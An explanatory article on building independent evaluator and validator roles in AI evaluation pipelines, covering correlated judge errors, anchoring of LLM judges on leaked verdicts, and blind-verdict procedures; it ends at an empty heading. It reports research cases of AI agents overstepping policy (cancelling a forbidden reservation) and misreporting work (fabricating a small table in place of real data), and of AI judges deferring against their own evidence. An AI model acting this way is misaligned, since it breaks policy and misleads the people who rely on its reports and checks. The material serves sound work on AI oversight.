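# Designing independent evaluator and validator roles in AI evaluation pipelines

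## What evaluators and validators do, and what makes them independent

An AI evaluation tests an AI model or agent, called the subject system, by giving it a task and grading what it does. The evaluator is the person, program or model that gives the first verdict on the output, usually a pass or a fail. Evaluators make mistakes, so some evaluations add a validator and an adjudicator. The validator is a second person, program or model that checks whether the evaluator's verdict is right, and the adjudicator decides when the two disagree. Hospitals do something similar when a second radiologist reads a scan. A validator adds nothing if it copies the evaluator's verdict, and it adds little if the two tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

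### One transcript, from agent to score

The benchmark tau2-bench has an AI agent act as a customer service representative who can look up and change records in a company's database. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 of these conversations in the benchmark's airline and retail settings. In one, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent should refuse, but it uses the cancellation tool to cancel the reservation, and the conversation ends politely.

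An evaluator can grade an agent's transcript or its outcome. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the transcript as the complete record of an attempt, including the agent's tool calls and intermediate results, and the outcome as the state of the environment at the end. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that claim is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database holds a booking. In Im's episode, a language model that read the transcript passed the attempt, but a program that compared the final database with the correct one for that task failed it.

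Suppose a team uses that language model as its evaluator and the database comparison as its validator. The evaluator records a pass, the validator records a fail, and the team's software sends the case to an adjudicator, such as a colleague who knows the airline's rules. She checks the policy, finds that it forbade the cancellation, and records a fail. The team then reports a pass rate, which is the number of final passes divided by the number of transcripts. This transcript counts as a fail, but would have counted as a pass without the validator.

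An adjudicator is needed because the validator can also be wrong. For example, Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in tau2-bench on which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The benchmark scored this as a failure, although the customer got a better result than the one in the answer key.

A miss is a pass given to an output that should fail, and a false alarm is a fail given to an output that should pass. To count either, a team needs reference labels, which are verdicts it treats as true while testing its evaluator and validator. Im had two people separately label 120 episodes for whether the agent had handled the task, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone.

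### LLM judges and meta-judges

Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and humans. Code is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it can reject a good solution that the code's author did not foresee. Human experts set the standard for the other two and cost the most. An LLM judge, a large language model acting as evaluator or validator, can assess open-ended work at machine speed. It also needs no answer key, which a company with a live service seldom has.

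You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic LLM judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the output under evaluation, C is whatever else the judge receives, such as a scoring guide or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. This kind of judge has only x and C as evidence, so it cannot use a decisive fact from a database unless someone copies that fact into the prompt. Some newer judges run tools to gather evidence before they decide.

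The accuracy of such judges depends heavily on what they grade. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark on building financial spreadsheets, reports 96.4% accuracy for its tool-using judge, measured against the verdicts of human experts. The judge in Im's study gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2%. In 11 of the labelled episodes, annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on how much of the transcript and policy it received. A judge built on a stronger model still passed 6. With the policy document in its prompt, the stronger judge caught all 11, but it then failed most of the episodes in which the agent had behaved correctly. Eleven cases is a small sample, but it shows that a consistent judge can still miss one kind of failure, and that reducing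 those misses can produce many more false alarms.

An LLM that checks another judge is usually called a meta-judge. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) compares the two roles. A judge receives the original prompt and the model's answer, and produces a score or ranking. A meta-judge also receives the judge's evaluation, and its task is to validate, correct or criticise it. In the notation above, the meta-judge computes something like M(x, C, ŷ, r), where r is the evaluator's stated reasons.

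A second evaluator is different. It gets x and C again and answers the old question: did the agent do the job? The meta-judge answers a new one: did the judge get it right? That lets it catch, for example, an evaluator that quotes the scoring guide correctly and then draws the opposite conclusion. But it reads the evaluator's answer before it has formed one of its own, and so it may produce an echo, an agreement that comes from the evaluator's verdict and not from the case. (Researchers have run experiments on how much a visible verdict sways a validator; the next section covers them.)

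Either design can fill the validator's role. A second evaluator becomes a validator once someone compares its verdict with the first evaluator's and acts on the difference.

### What people mean by "independent"

The word covers at least three properties, and a validator can have any one of them without the others.

Independence can mean that the validator has not seen the evaluator's verdict. A blind verdict is one that a judge records before seeing anyone else's verdict or reasons. A team can guarantee this by leaving the evaluator's output out of the validator's prompt. Blindness keeps the validator from copying the evaluator, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that both judges are already prone to make. If Im's team had used a second run of the same judge as its validator, that run would have been blind and would still have confirmed nearly every one of those forbidden changes.

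Independence can mean that the validator does not share the evaluator's errors. No procedure guarantees this, and the only way to find out is to compare both judges' verdicts with reference labels. *MBABench-2.0* graded 90 spreadsheets three times each with one judge, and all three runs agreed on 90.0% of the criteria. If each run had made its mistakes independently, at the judge's average error rate, the figure would have been 89.7%. The judge's mistakes therefore seem to have been mostly random, and a rerun would have exposed many of them. In Im's study, which also had one model check itself, a rerun would have exposed almost none.

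Independence can also mean that no single party funds both judges, configures them, and decides which of their findings others can read. An outside auditor who runs the company's own LLM judge with the company's own prompt is independent in this sense, but will repeat the judge's errors. One engineer may run both an LLM judge and a database comparison, which err for different reasons, but still be free to delete results she dislikes.

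Developers rarely make clear which of these they have. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 artifacts on agent harnesses, the software that surrounds an AI agent and connects it to its tools. Many mention tests, critics, judges or reviewers, but only four clearly showed that the validator was independent, and 36 more gave partial evidence. The paper also lists ways a formal separation can fail in practice. A different model may rely on the same incomplete record, and a human reviewer may receive a summary that the agent wrote.

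Software engineers met this problem long before there were LLM judges. For critical systems they use independent verification and validation, in which a separate team checks the developers' work. (Their "validation" means showing that a system serves its purpose, which is a little different from checking a verdict.) A 1993 report on the Space Shuttle's software, the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, called independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of the practice. The usual definition comes from Standard 1012 of the IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In the standard's 2004 edition IEEE (2005) divides independence into three dimensions:

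- Technical: the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools.
- Managerial: the checkers sit in a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and report without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial: an organisation other than the developers' controls the checkers' budget.

The current edition, published in August 2025, covers systems and hardware as well as software (IEEE, 2025). NASA's *SWE-141*, the handbook entry that requires such checks for the agency's largest projects, lists the same three dimensions.

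Managerial and financial independence are both about control. Technical independence is partly about not seeing the developers' reasoning. In the standard, this is meant to provide a "fresh viewpoint" that catches subtle errors overlooked by people close to the work. None of the definitions requires a count of the errors the two teams have in common, so meeting them doesn't show that the fresh viewpoint has this effect.

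In *Who Verifies the Builder*, Sion and April (2026) apply the scheme to coding agents. Technical independence means that the verifying agent must not share the building agent's conversation, rationale or files, and may run on a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's control loop does not start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with independence of incentives, because a verifier rewarded for the builder's success has the same incentives as the builder. To test the idea, they planted 46 faults in three small services. A verifier with a fresh context detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a verifier from a different provider did not improve detection further.

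### Separate programs that failed together

Teams that work separately can still make the same errors. The best-known evidence for this is forty years old and comes from N-version programming, a technique for making software reliable in which several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. The technique should improve reliability because, if two versions each fail once in a thousand runs and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million.

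*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Every program got a different set of tests, so that a common test could not filter out common faults. Then all 27 programs ran on the same one million inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

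Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reanalysed the data. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

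In the published tables, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, both versions would have failed on the same input less than once on average. Instead, version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed.

The students made similar mistakes without copying one another. Some assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true on paper but false at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same kinds of errors.

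Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had tested only one problem, that the programs were short, and that most of the programmers had little experience outside their degree courses. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it fails. Some of the technique's advocates attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that the critics had described it inaccurately.

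Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found the same result with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave one specification to coding agents from several vendors and obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. On a million inputs, they counted 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Much of the overlap came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

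Shared errors are harder to detect in judges' pass/fail verdicts than in programs' outputs. Two programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong outputs, in which case comparing them reveals the failure. A pass/fail verdict can be wrong in only one way, so two judges who both err on a transcript always agree, and comparing their verdicts won't reveal the error.

### Independent errors, given the true answer

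Knight and Leveson used the textbook definition of independence: two events are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Applied to the verdicts of two judges, this would be the wrong test. Two good judges ought to agree often, because both are following the truth. The definition has to apply to their errors, with the true answer held fixed. Among outputs that should fail, the errors are independent if

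P(validator misses | evaluator misses) = P(validator misses)

and the same must hold for false alarms among the outputs that should pass.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a team has 1,000 transcripts, of which 200 should fail and 800 should pass. The evaluator wrongly passes 40 of the 200 (20%) and wrongly fails 40 of the 800 (5%). The validator has the same two error rates. These numbers stay the same from here on.

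The evaluator alone would report a pass rate of 80%, which is correct only because its misses and false alarms cancel out. Eighty of its verdicts are wrong, but the pass rate doesn't show these errors.

Each judge fails 200 of the 1,000 transcripts. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would fail the same transcript about 40 times (a fifth of a fifth of 1,000). With independent errors, both judges fail the same 130 transcripts, of which 128 deserve to fail and 2 do not. The verdicts are therefore strongly related even though the errors are independent.

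What the team most needs to know is how many bad transcripts get past both judges. These are the shared misses, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who call them false agreement, derive their rate in a few lines. Take only the outputs that should fail. Let E₁ equal 1 when the evaluator misses and 0 when it does not, and let E₂ do the same for the validator. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the shared-miss rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

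Cov(E₁, E₂) = shared-miss rate − p₁·p₂

The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

shared-miss rate = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone produces. The second is the extra overlap from erring on the same items.

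In the example, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.2, so the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. If ρ is 0, the rate is 0.04, or 8 of the 200 transcripts. If ρ is 0.5, the rate is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 24 transcripts. A validator that copies the evaluator has a ρ of 1 and shares all 40.

| Error correlation | Shared misses | Evaluator's misses that the validator exposes | Chance that the validator misses what the evaluator missed |
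|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 of 40 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 16 of 40 | 60% |
| 1 (copying) | 40 | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The validator is equally accurate in all three rows, so a team that chose it for accuracy alone could not tell which row it was in. The team could not tell from the transcripts on which the judges agree, either. If false alarms are also independent, the top row has 8 shared misses and 722 transcripts that both judges correctly passed, and the verdicts are the same for both groups. An adjudicator who reviews only disagreements would never see the 8 misses. Agreement statistics, discussed again under measurement, also count these misses as agreement.

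The formula also shows that a lower error correlation doesn't always mean fewer shared misses. As Gorbett and colleagues point out, a more diverse checker may simply make more mistakes. If the validator in the example missed 40% of bad transcripts, independently of the evaluator, 16 would get past both. If it missed only 10%, with an error correlation of 0.3, about 11 would. Whatever the correlation, the number of shared misses can't exceed the number made by the more accurate judge.

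An error correlation of exactly zero is hard to reach, even for judges with no connection to each other, because some cases are harder than others, as Knight and Leveson suspected. Suppose that neither judge misses any of 100 easy transcripts among the 200 bad ones, but each misses 40% of the other 100. Each judge still misses 20% overall. Their misses on the hard transcripts are independent of each other, so both judges miss 16% of those 100. They therefore share 16 misses instead of 8, which gives an error correlation of 0.25.

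## Hiding the evaluator's verdict from the validator

Some of the correlation between the evaluator's and validator's errors comes from hard cases, which a team can do little about. Some also comes from showing the validator the evaluator's verdict, which a team can usually avoid by leaving the verdict out of the validator's prompt. Teams often include it by accident because many systems pass one record from step to step, and each step adds its scores, labels and notes.

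### A random score in the prompt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether such leftovers matter. They prepared 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, with one fixed answer of moderate to good quality for each. Eight language models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. The prompt came in three versions:

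- The first contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide.
- The second added a line saying that the answer was a revision.
- The third added that line, an attempt number and a prior score, which the experimenters drew at random from the range between 0 and 3.99.

The prior score was therefore always a rejection and carried no information about the answer, though the prompt presented it as genuine. The experiment used four randomness settings and 100 calls for each combination of model, task, prompt version and setting, for a total of 192,000 calls.

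The answers were the same in all three versions, so an independent judge should have given them the same average score each time. Seven of the eight models scored lower when the prompt contained the full block of metadata. The table compares the third version with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
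| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The last two changes in acceptance were within statistical noise. The effect was also much weaker for code review than for the other three task types.

In a closer test on one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision line alone and 4.36 with the full block. Whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. The full-block prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which field caused the drop. But deleting the score while leaving the attempt count may not remove much of the effect.

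The same paper reports a test closer to a validator's work. It used a company's 441 messages from a compliance system, each with a human label. An older classifier had labelled about half of them correctly, and GPT-4.1 re-examined the 222 it had got wrong. With no earlier label in the prompt, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them, or about 48 messages. Including the classifier's wrong label in the prompt roughly halved that, to 11.3%, or about 25 messages.

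The experimenters deliberately attached a wrong label to each of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, but it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 when the label was shown.

### Judges that check the evidence and then defer

These judges could only read. A judge that can query the database or run the code might be harder to sway, because it can gather its own evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four more recent models, each with tools and the subject system's full transcript. The five datasets of agent tasks covered databases, file systems, web research, terminal work and software fixes, and each dataset's own checks provided the true answers.

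Each judge first decided every item three times, and the majority became its blind verdict. It then decided each item three more times with one extra sentence in its instructions. According to this sentence, a domain expert had already reviewed the transcript and confidently determined either that the agent met all of the requirements or that it left some unmet, whichever contradicted the judge's blind verdict.

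A harmful flip is a correct blind verdict that becomes wrong after the judge sees another verdict. Averaged over the five datasets, the note flipped 40% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 39% of Qwen3-235B's, 27% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Rates for a single judge on a single dataset ranged from 3%, for Sonnet on software fixes, to 77%, for Qwen on database tasks (36 of 47 verdicts). Sonnet had produced the software fixes itself, which may have made the note less likely to change its approvals to rejections.

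Opus was the most accurate of the four models without a note, at 76.3%. With a false note on every item it had judged correctly, its accuracy would have been 47.0%, the lowest of the four. A team that picks its validator by accuracy on cases without a note will not find out how easily that validator defers to one.

Brown and colleagues then had a panel of three language models compare each flipped run with the same judge's run without the note and sort the harmful flips into three kinds.

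**Over-trust** occurs when the judge reaches the right conclusion and then overrides it. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge with the note ran its queries, confirmed that all 200 were there, and wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates" success. It then failed the agent, adding, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

The judge can hallucinate a reason for the verdict in the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files into the correct folders, but failed the agent on the speculation that the real test probably looked at a different directory.

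**Under-investigation.** The judge stops investigating too early. One task called for an analysis of a database with about 300,000 employees, but the agent made up a 12-row table and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note saying that the work was complete, it made 11 tool calls and gave 95.

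Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. The two open-weight judges had a more even mix of causes. Extra checking could help a judge that stops too early, but it does little for one that already has the right answer. Both Claude judges flipped somewhat more often on runs where they had taken more steps. The experimenters did not control the number of steps, so harder items may explain part of that pattern.

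The evaluator in an ordinary pipeline is seldom a "domain expert", so these rates probably overstate the effect of a typical visible verdict. Brown and colleagues varied the wording to see how much the claimed authority mattered. They gave Sonnet 4.6 failing transcripts and a fixed list of error types, and asked which errors were present. When a note attributed to a domain expert asserted that all of them were present, the judge marked 80% of the types it had previously left unmarked. This fell to 38% when the note was attributed to an earlier LLM judge. The 38% figure is the relevant one for most validators, and it is still large. A note that asked the judge to verify the errors, without asserting that they were present, had an effect of 22 to 24%.

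In the pass/fail test, even a note with no authority behind it flipped 11% of correct verdicts on average. The writer of the note said they had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished.

On four of the five datasets, visible notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success. In the web research tasks, the rates were 53% and 14%. The pattern reversed for the software fixes, with 21% for failure and 36% for success. A team therefore can't assume that a leaked verdict will only make its validator stricter.

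Leaked information can sway a validator even when it isn't anyone's opinion of the output. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and sometimes a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the entries from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors from the texts alone, but only 1 when it also received the line from the record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the small open model Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. The judges also caught fewer errors when the line stated only that no replacement was recorded, which was true.

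The effect has limits. Shah and colleagues cite other work in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, and conclude that deference depends on the task and the form of the signal. The random scores had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B. But a team cannot know in advance how its own validator will behave, and leaving out the verdict has little downside.

### Warnings, step-by-step reasoning and other remedies

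Several groups have left the verdict visible and tried to keep it from influencing the judge. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two instructions on GPT-4.1. One warned the judge to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The other told it to analyse the answer step by step, criterion by criterion, before scoring.

On a summarisation task, neither the warning nor step-by-step analysis helped. The metadata lowered the average score by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis. The warning worked better on the compliance messages that the classifier had got right. Accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not the label was planted, and 4.3% of the judge's correct verdicts changed to that label, compared with 10.2% under the ordinary prompt and 13.4% with step-by-step analysis. The researchers don't recommend any of the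 prompts for general use, and they advise removing the metadata where the workflow allows it.

Shah and colleagues also tried warning the judges that the record was incomplete. This restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, though the gain for Claude was not statistically significant. For Gemma, it recovered at most 5 of the 13 lost catches. Where catches came back, false alarms about documents still in force came back too.

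Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet 4.6 and measured how each affected harmful and helpful flips. In a helpful flip, the judge corrects a wrong blind verdict after seeing the note.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line saying that earlier reviews may be unreliable and the judge should reach its own conclusion | 5% | 12% |
| A short guide to careful checking, drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
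| A requirement to cite observed evidence for every criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass that overturns a fail if it cites no specific failure | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction did best against harmful flips and cost nothing, but it also removed more than half of the helpful ones. It was written with knowledge of what kind of note the judge would see, so a team defending against unknown leaks would probably do worse.

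*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found the same trade-off in a different setting. Models answered questions alone, then again after learning that several other models unanimously preferred a different answer. Almost every remedy that made a model better at resisting wrong peers made it worse at accepting correct ones. The exception was reasoning through the question first, which helped with both only in exam subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. On harder science questions and obscure facts, it was no better than the other remedies. This may be why step-by-step analysis did so little for GPT-4.1, since neither the quality of a summary nor the label of a borderline message can be worked out step by step like a sum.

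### Does hiding the verdict waste information?

Brown and colleagues argue against simply hiding earlier verdicts. They call for "calibration, not censorship", meaning that a judge should see earlier verdicts but credit them only when its own investigation agrees. Their best argument is the helpful flips, cases where a note about the earlier verdict led the judge to correct its own. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from opening the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the agent. With a note saying the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film was missing, and correctly failed the agent.

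About a third of the helpful flips involved new evidence like this. In another 29% the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right, and in 38% it reinterpreted evidence it already had. So hiding a verdict does lose some information, but less than the 30% rate suggests.

How much harm the loss does depends on what happens after the validator decides. If the two judges' errors are independent and the validator is blind, the judges disagree on 140 of the 1,000 transcripts from the previous section. If an adjudicator settles all 140 correctly, the only remaining errors are the 8 misses and 2 false alarms that both judges share.

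If the validator sees the evaluator's verdict first and flips at the rates in the table above, it abandons 18% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones when the evaluator contradicts it. It keeps its verdict whenever the evaluator agrees.

| | Blind | Verdict visible | Visible, with the one-line instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator's own errors | 80 | 72 | 75 |
| Disagreements for the adjudicator | 140 | 106 | 128 |
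| Shared misses | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong verdicts after adjudication | 10 | 23 | 14 |

The pipeline ends up with more than twice as many wrong verdicts when the validator sees the evaluator's verdict, even though the validator itself makes fewer errors and looks better by most ordinary measures, including agreement with the evaluator. Because the only options are pass and fail, every time the validator switches to the evaluator's verdict, a disagreement becomes an agreement. When the evaluator is right, this saves the adjudicator some work on a case she would have settled anyway, but when the evaluator is wrong, it hides the error from her.

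The rates come from a note attributed to an expert, and real adjudicators make mistakes, so the true gap is probably narrower. The argument also depends on having an adjudicator. If the validator's verdict is final, as it was for the judges that Brown and colleagues studied, 72 errors are better than 80 and the objection is partly right.

A pipeline can still have both if the validator records its verdict blind and only then sees the evaluator's verdict and reasons. The validator can then follow up anything useful in them with a new search, such as the one for the archived page. This order also leaves room for the meta-judge's job of checking the evaluator's reasoning, which requires reading it.

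The pipeline has to preserve the first verdict when a later step revisits it, because revised verdicts are not reliably better. In a small pilot for *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a model audited 30 pairs of computer functions for security flaws, using notes from an automatic code analyser. When prompted in a further step to revisit its verdicts in light of the concerns raised, it changed seven. Five of those changes introduced false alarms about functions that programmers had already repaired.

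### People who review a model's labels

Putting a person in the validator's role does not remove the problem. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment with 410 paid online annotators. The main part used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Each excerpt had five annotators, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or already highlighted.

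The majority labels from annotators who didn't see GPT-4's suggestions overlapped with 40% of those suggestions. Among annotators who saw them, the overlap was 81 to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The annotators with suggestions worked no faster, though they had one extra question per excerpt. Most of these groups reported more confidence in their answers. They also failed no more of the simple comprehension checks, so inattention is unlikely to explain the higher overlap.

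The researchers then graded the model against each set of human labels using its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. When the suggestions came from Llama 3.1 70B, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so its score rose because the people who saw its suggestions chose labels closer to its own.

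The content of the data also changed. Annotators working alone found four excerpts in which someone said they based vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

These were crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts may be less swayed by the model's suggestions. Because the task was subjective, some of those suggestions may also have been improvements. But a team that uses people to check an LLM judge wants to know whether those people would have reached the same verdict without seeing the judge's, and labels collected this way can't show that.

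The effect also appears in tasks with definite answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had already annotated. Requiring them to enter the correct value for every error they reported made reporting an error more work than approving it, and they corrected fewer errors than when they only had to flag them. Participants with a less favourable attitude to AI were more accurate overall, because they let fewer of its mistakes through.

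Published validation studies still differ on whether they hide the evaluator's verdict from the validator. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators reviewed a model's emotion labels for 40 texts and agreed with 70 to 80% of them. The researchers then tried a blind condition, but went back to showing the labels when the annotators reviewed 160 more texts. Agreement measured with the labels visible shows how many of them people were willing to accept.

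Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more open about the weakness in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They used an LLM to decide whether other judges' explanations identified the real error in an answer. One annotator checked 120 of the LLM's decisions and agreed with 110 (91.7%), giving a kappa (agreement adjusted for chance) of 0.826. The annotator could see the LLM's decisions, so the paper calls the kappa an upper bound.

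The same caution should probably apply to their conclusion that the LLM never wrongly accepts an explanation. They infer this because the person overruled none of the LLM's 42 acceptances. In all ten disagreements, the LLM had rejected an explanation that the person accepted. An annotator who tended to go along with acceptances would have produced the same result.

A blind check can reveal more. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents doing office work, human reviewers gave 1,622 blind answers on points that an LLM judge had already ruled on. They agreed with the judge on 92.9%, close to the figure from Li and colleagues. But among the 234 answers in which a reviewer failed the agent's work, the judge had passed it in 29.5%. The reviewers can also be wrong, since two of them working blind disagreed on about one check in ten. But because they had not seen the judge's verdicts,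 their disagreements with it point to cases worth examining.

### Recording a blind verdict before the reveal

The procedure has five steps, and it is the same for models and people.

The first step is to list every field that could reveal the evaluator's verdict. Someone should read the validator's complete input for a few real cases, exactly as the validator receives it, and look for anything that suggests what the evaluator decided. Some fields reveal the verdict only indirectly and are harder to spot.

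| What the validator receives | How it reveals the verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, labels and confidence values | Directly | Remove them |
| Attempt or revision number | A third attempt implies two rejections | Remove it |
| Triage notes and reviewers' comments | They often state or hint at a conclusion | Hold them back until the reveal |
| File and folder names | An output may sit in a folder called "rejected" | Copy it to a neutral name |
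| Queue order | Fails may come first, or only passes may reach the validator | Mix passes and fails, then shuffle |
| The transcript itself | It may contain the evaluator's feedback from an earlier attempt | Cut the feedback, or start from a clean attempt |

The last row is easy to overlook, but Brown and colleagues found that a note inside the transcript still had a large effect, a little over half that of the same note in the judge's instructions.

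Removing the verdict field is easier than hiding how outputs were selected for validation. If a team sends its validator only the outputs that the evaluator passed, a validator that has been told this can infer every verdict. Adding a random sample of failed outputs to the queue solves this problem and also lets the validator find outputs that the evaluator wrongly failed.

The safer way to hide the verdict is to build the validator's input from a short list of permitted items, such as the task, the output and the scoring guide. If the team instead copies the whole record and deletes the fields it recognises, any field someone adds later will leak. Access rights can enforce the separation, as the next section explains. For a human validator, the annotation screen needs to hide the model's label and make a fail no harder to enter than a pass.

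**3. The software locks the blind verdict.** It saves the validator's verdict and reasons with a timestamp before releasing anything else. Neither the validator nor the evaluator should be able to edit that entry later. An LLM validator needs two separate calls, because if a single prompt contains both the evaluator's verdict and an instruction to form an independent opinion first, the model can still see the verdict while forming its opinion.

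*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes the relabelling of a set of sentences for the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators made their own judgements before anyone considered the model's output, a choice the paper connects to the findings of Schroeder and colleagues. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

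**4. The team reveals the evaluator's verdict and reasons to the validator.** To save money, the team can limit this step to transcripts where the two verdicts differ, which in the example means 140 out of 1,000. The validator then gives a second verdict and names any evidence that changed its verdict.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, has a good format for this step. Reviewers first judged each case without seeing the reference verdict. If their verdict differed, they saw the case again with the reference verdict and the reasoning of the five LLM judges behind it. They could then revise their verdict, keep it or call the case ambiguous, giving a one-line reason for any of these choices. The instructions said that keeping their first verdict was acceptable and not an error to correct. The paper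 describes this second round as an audit, not blind annotation.

How the verdicts are shown can also help. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which describes a method for labelling historical documents, argues that a single suggestion invites human jurors to accept it, so the method gives them two conflicting outputs to choose between. A team could likewise show the blind verdict and the evaluator's verdict side by side, with the reasons for each but not who gave it.

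**5. The record should include both of the validator's verdicts, but only the first should count as independent evidence.** The customer-service agent from the previous section cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, and the evaluator passed it. If a blind validator fails it, then reads that the agent was polite and resolved the request, and changes its verdict to a pass, the record should contain the evaluator's pass, the validator's blind fail and its revised pass. The software sends the case to the adjudicator because the first two differ, and she can judge whether the validator had good reasons for changing its verdict. If the software kept only the validator's final verdict, it would record two passes and not send her the case.

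The rate at which the validator confirms the evaluator's verdicts should likewise come from the blind verdicts. Comparing these with the revised verdicts shows how readily the validator changes its verdict to match the evaluator's (the section on measurement describes a test based on this comparison).

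## Giving the validator its own evidence and method

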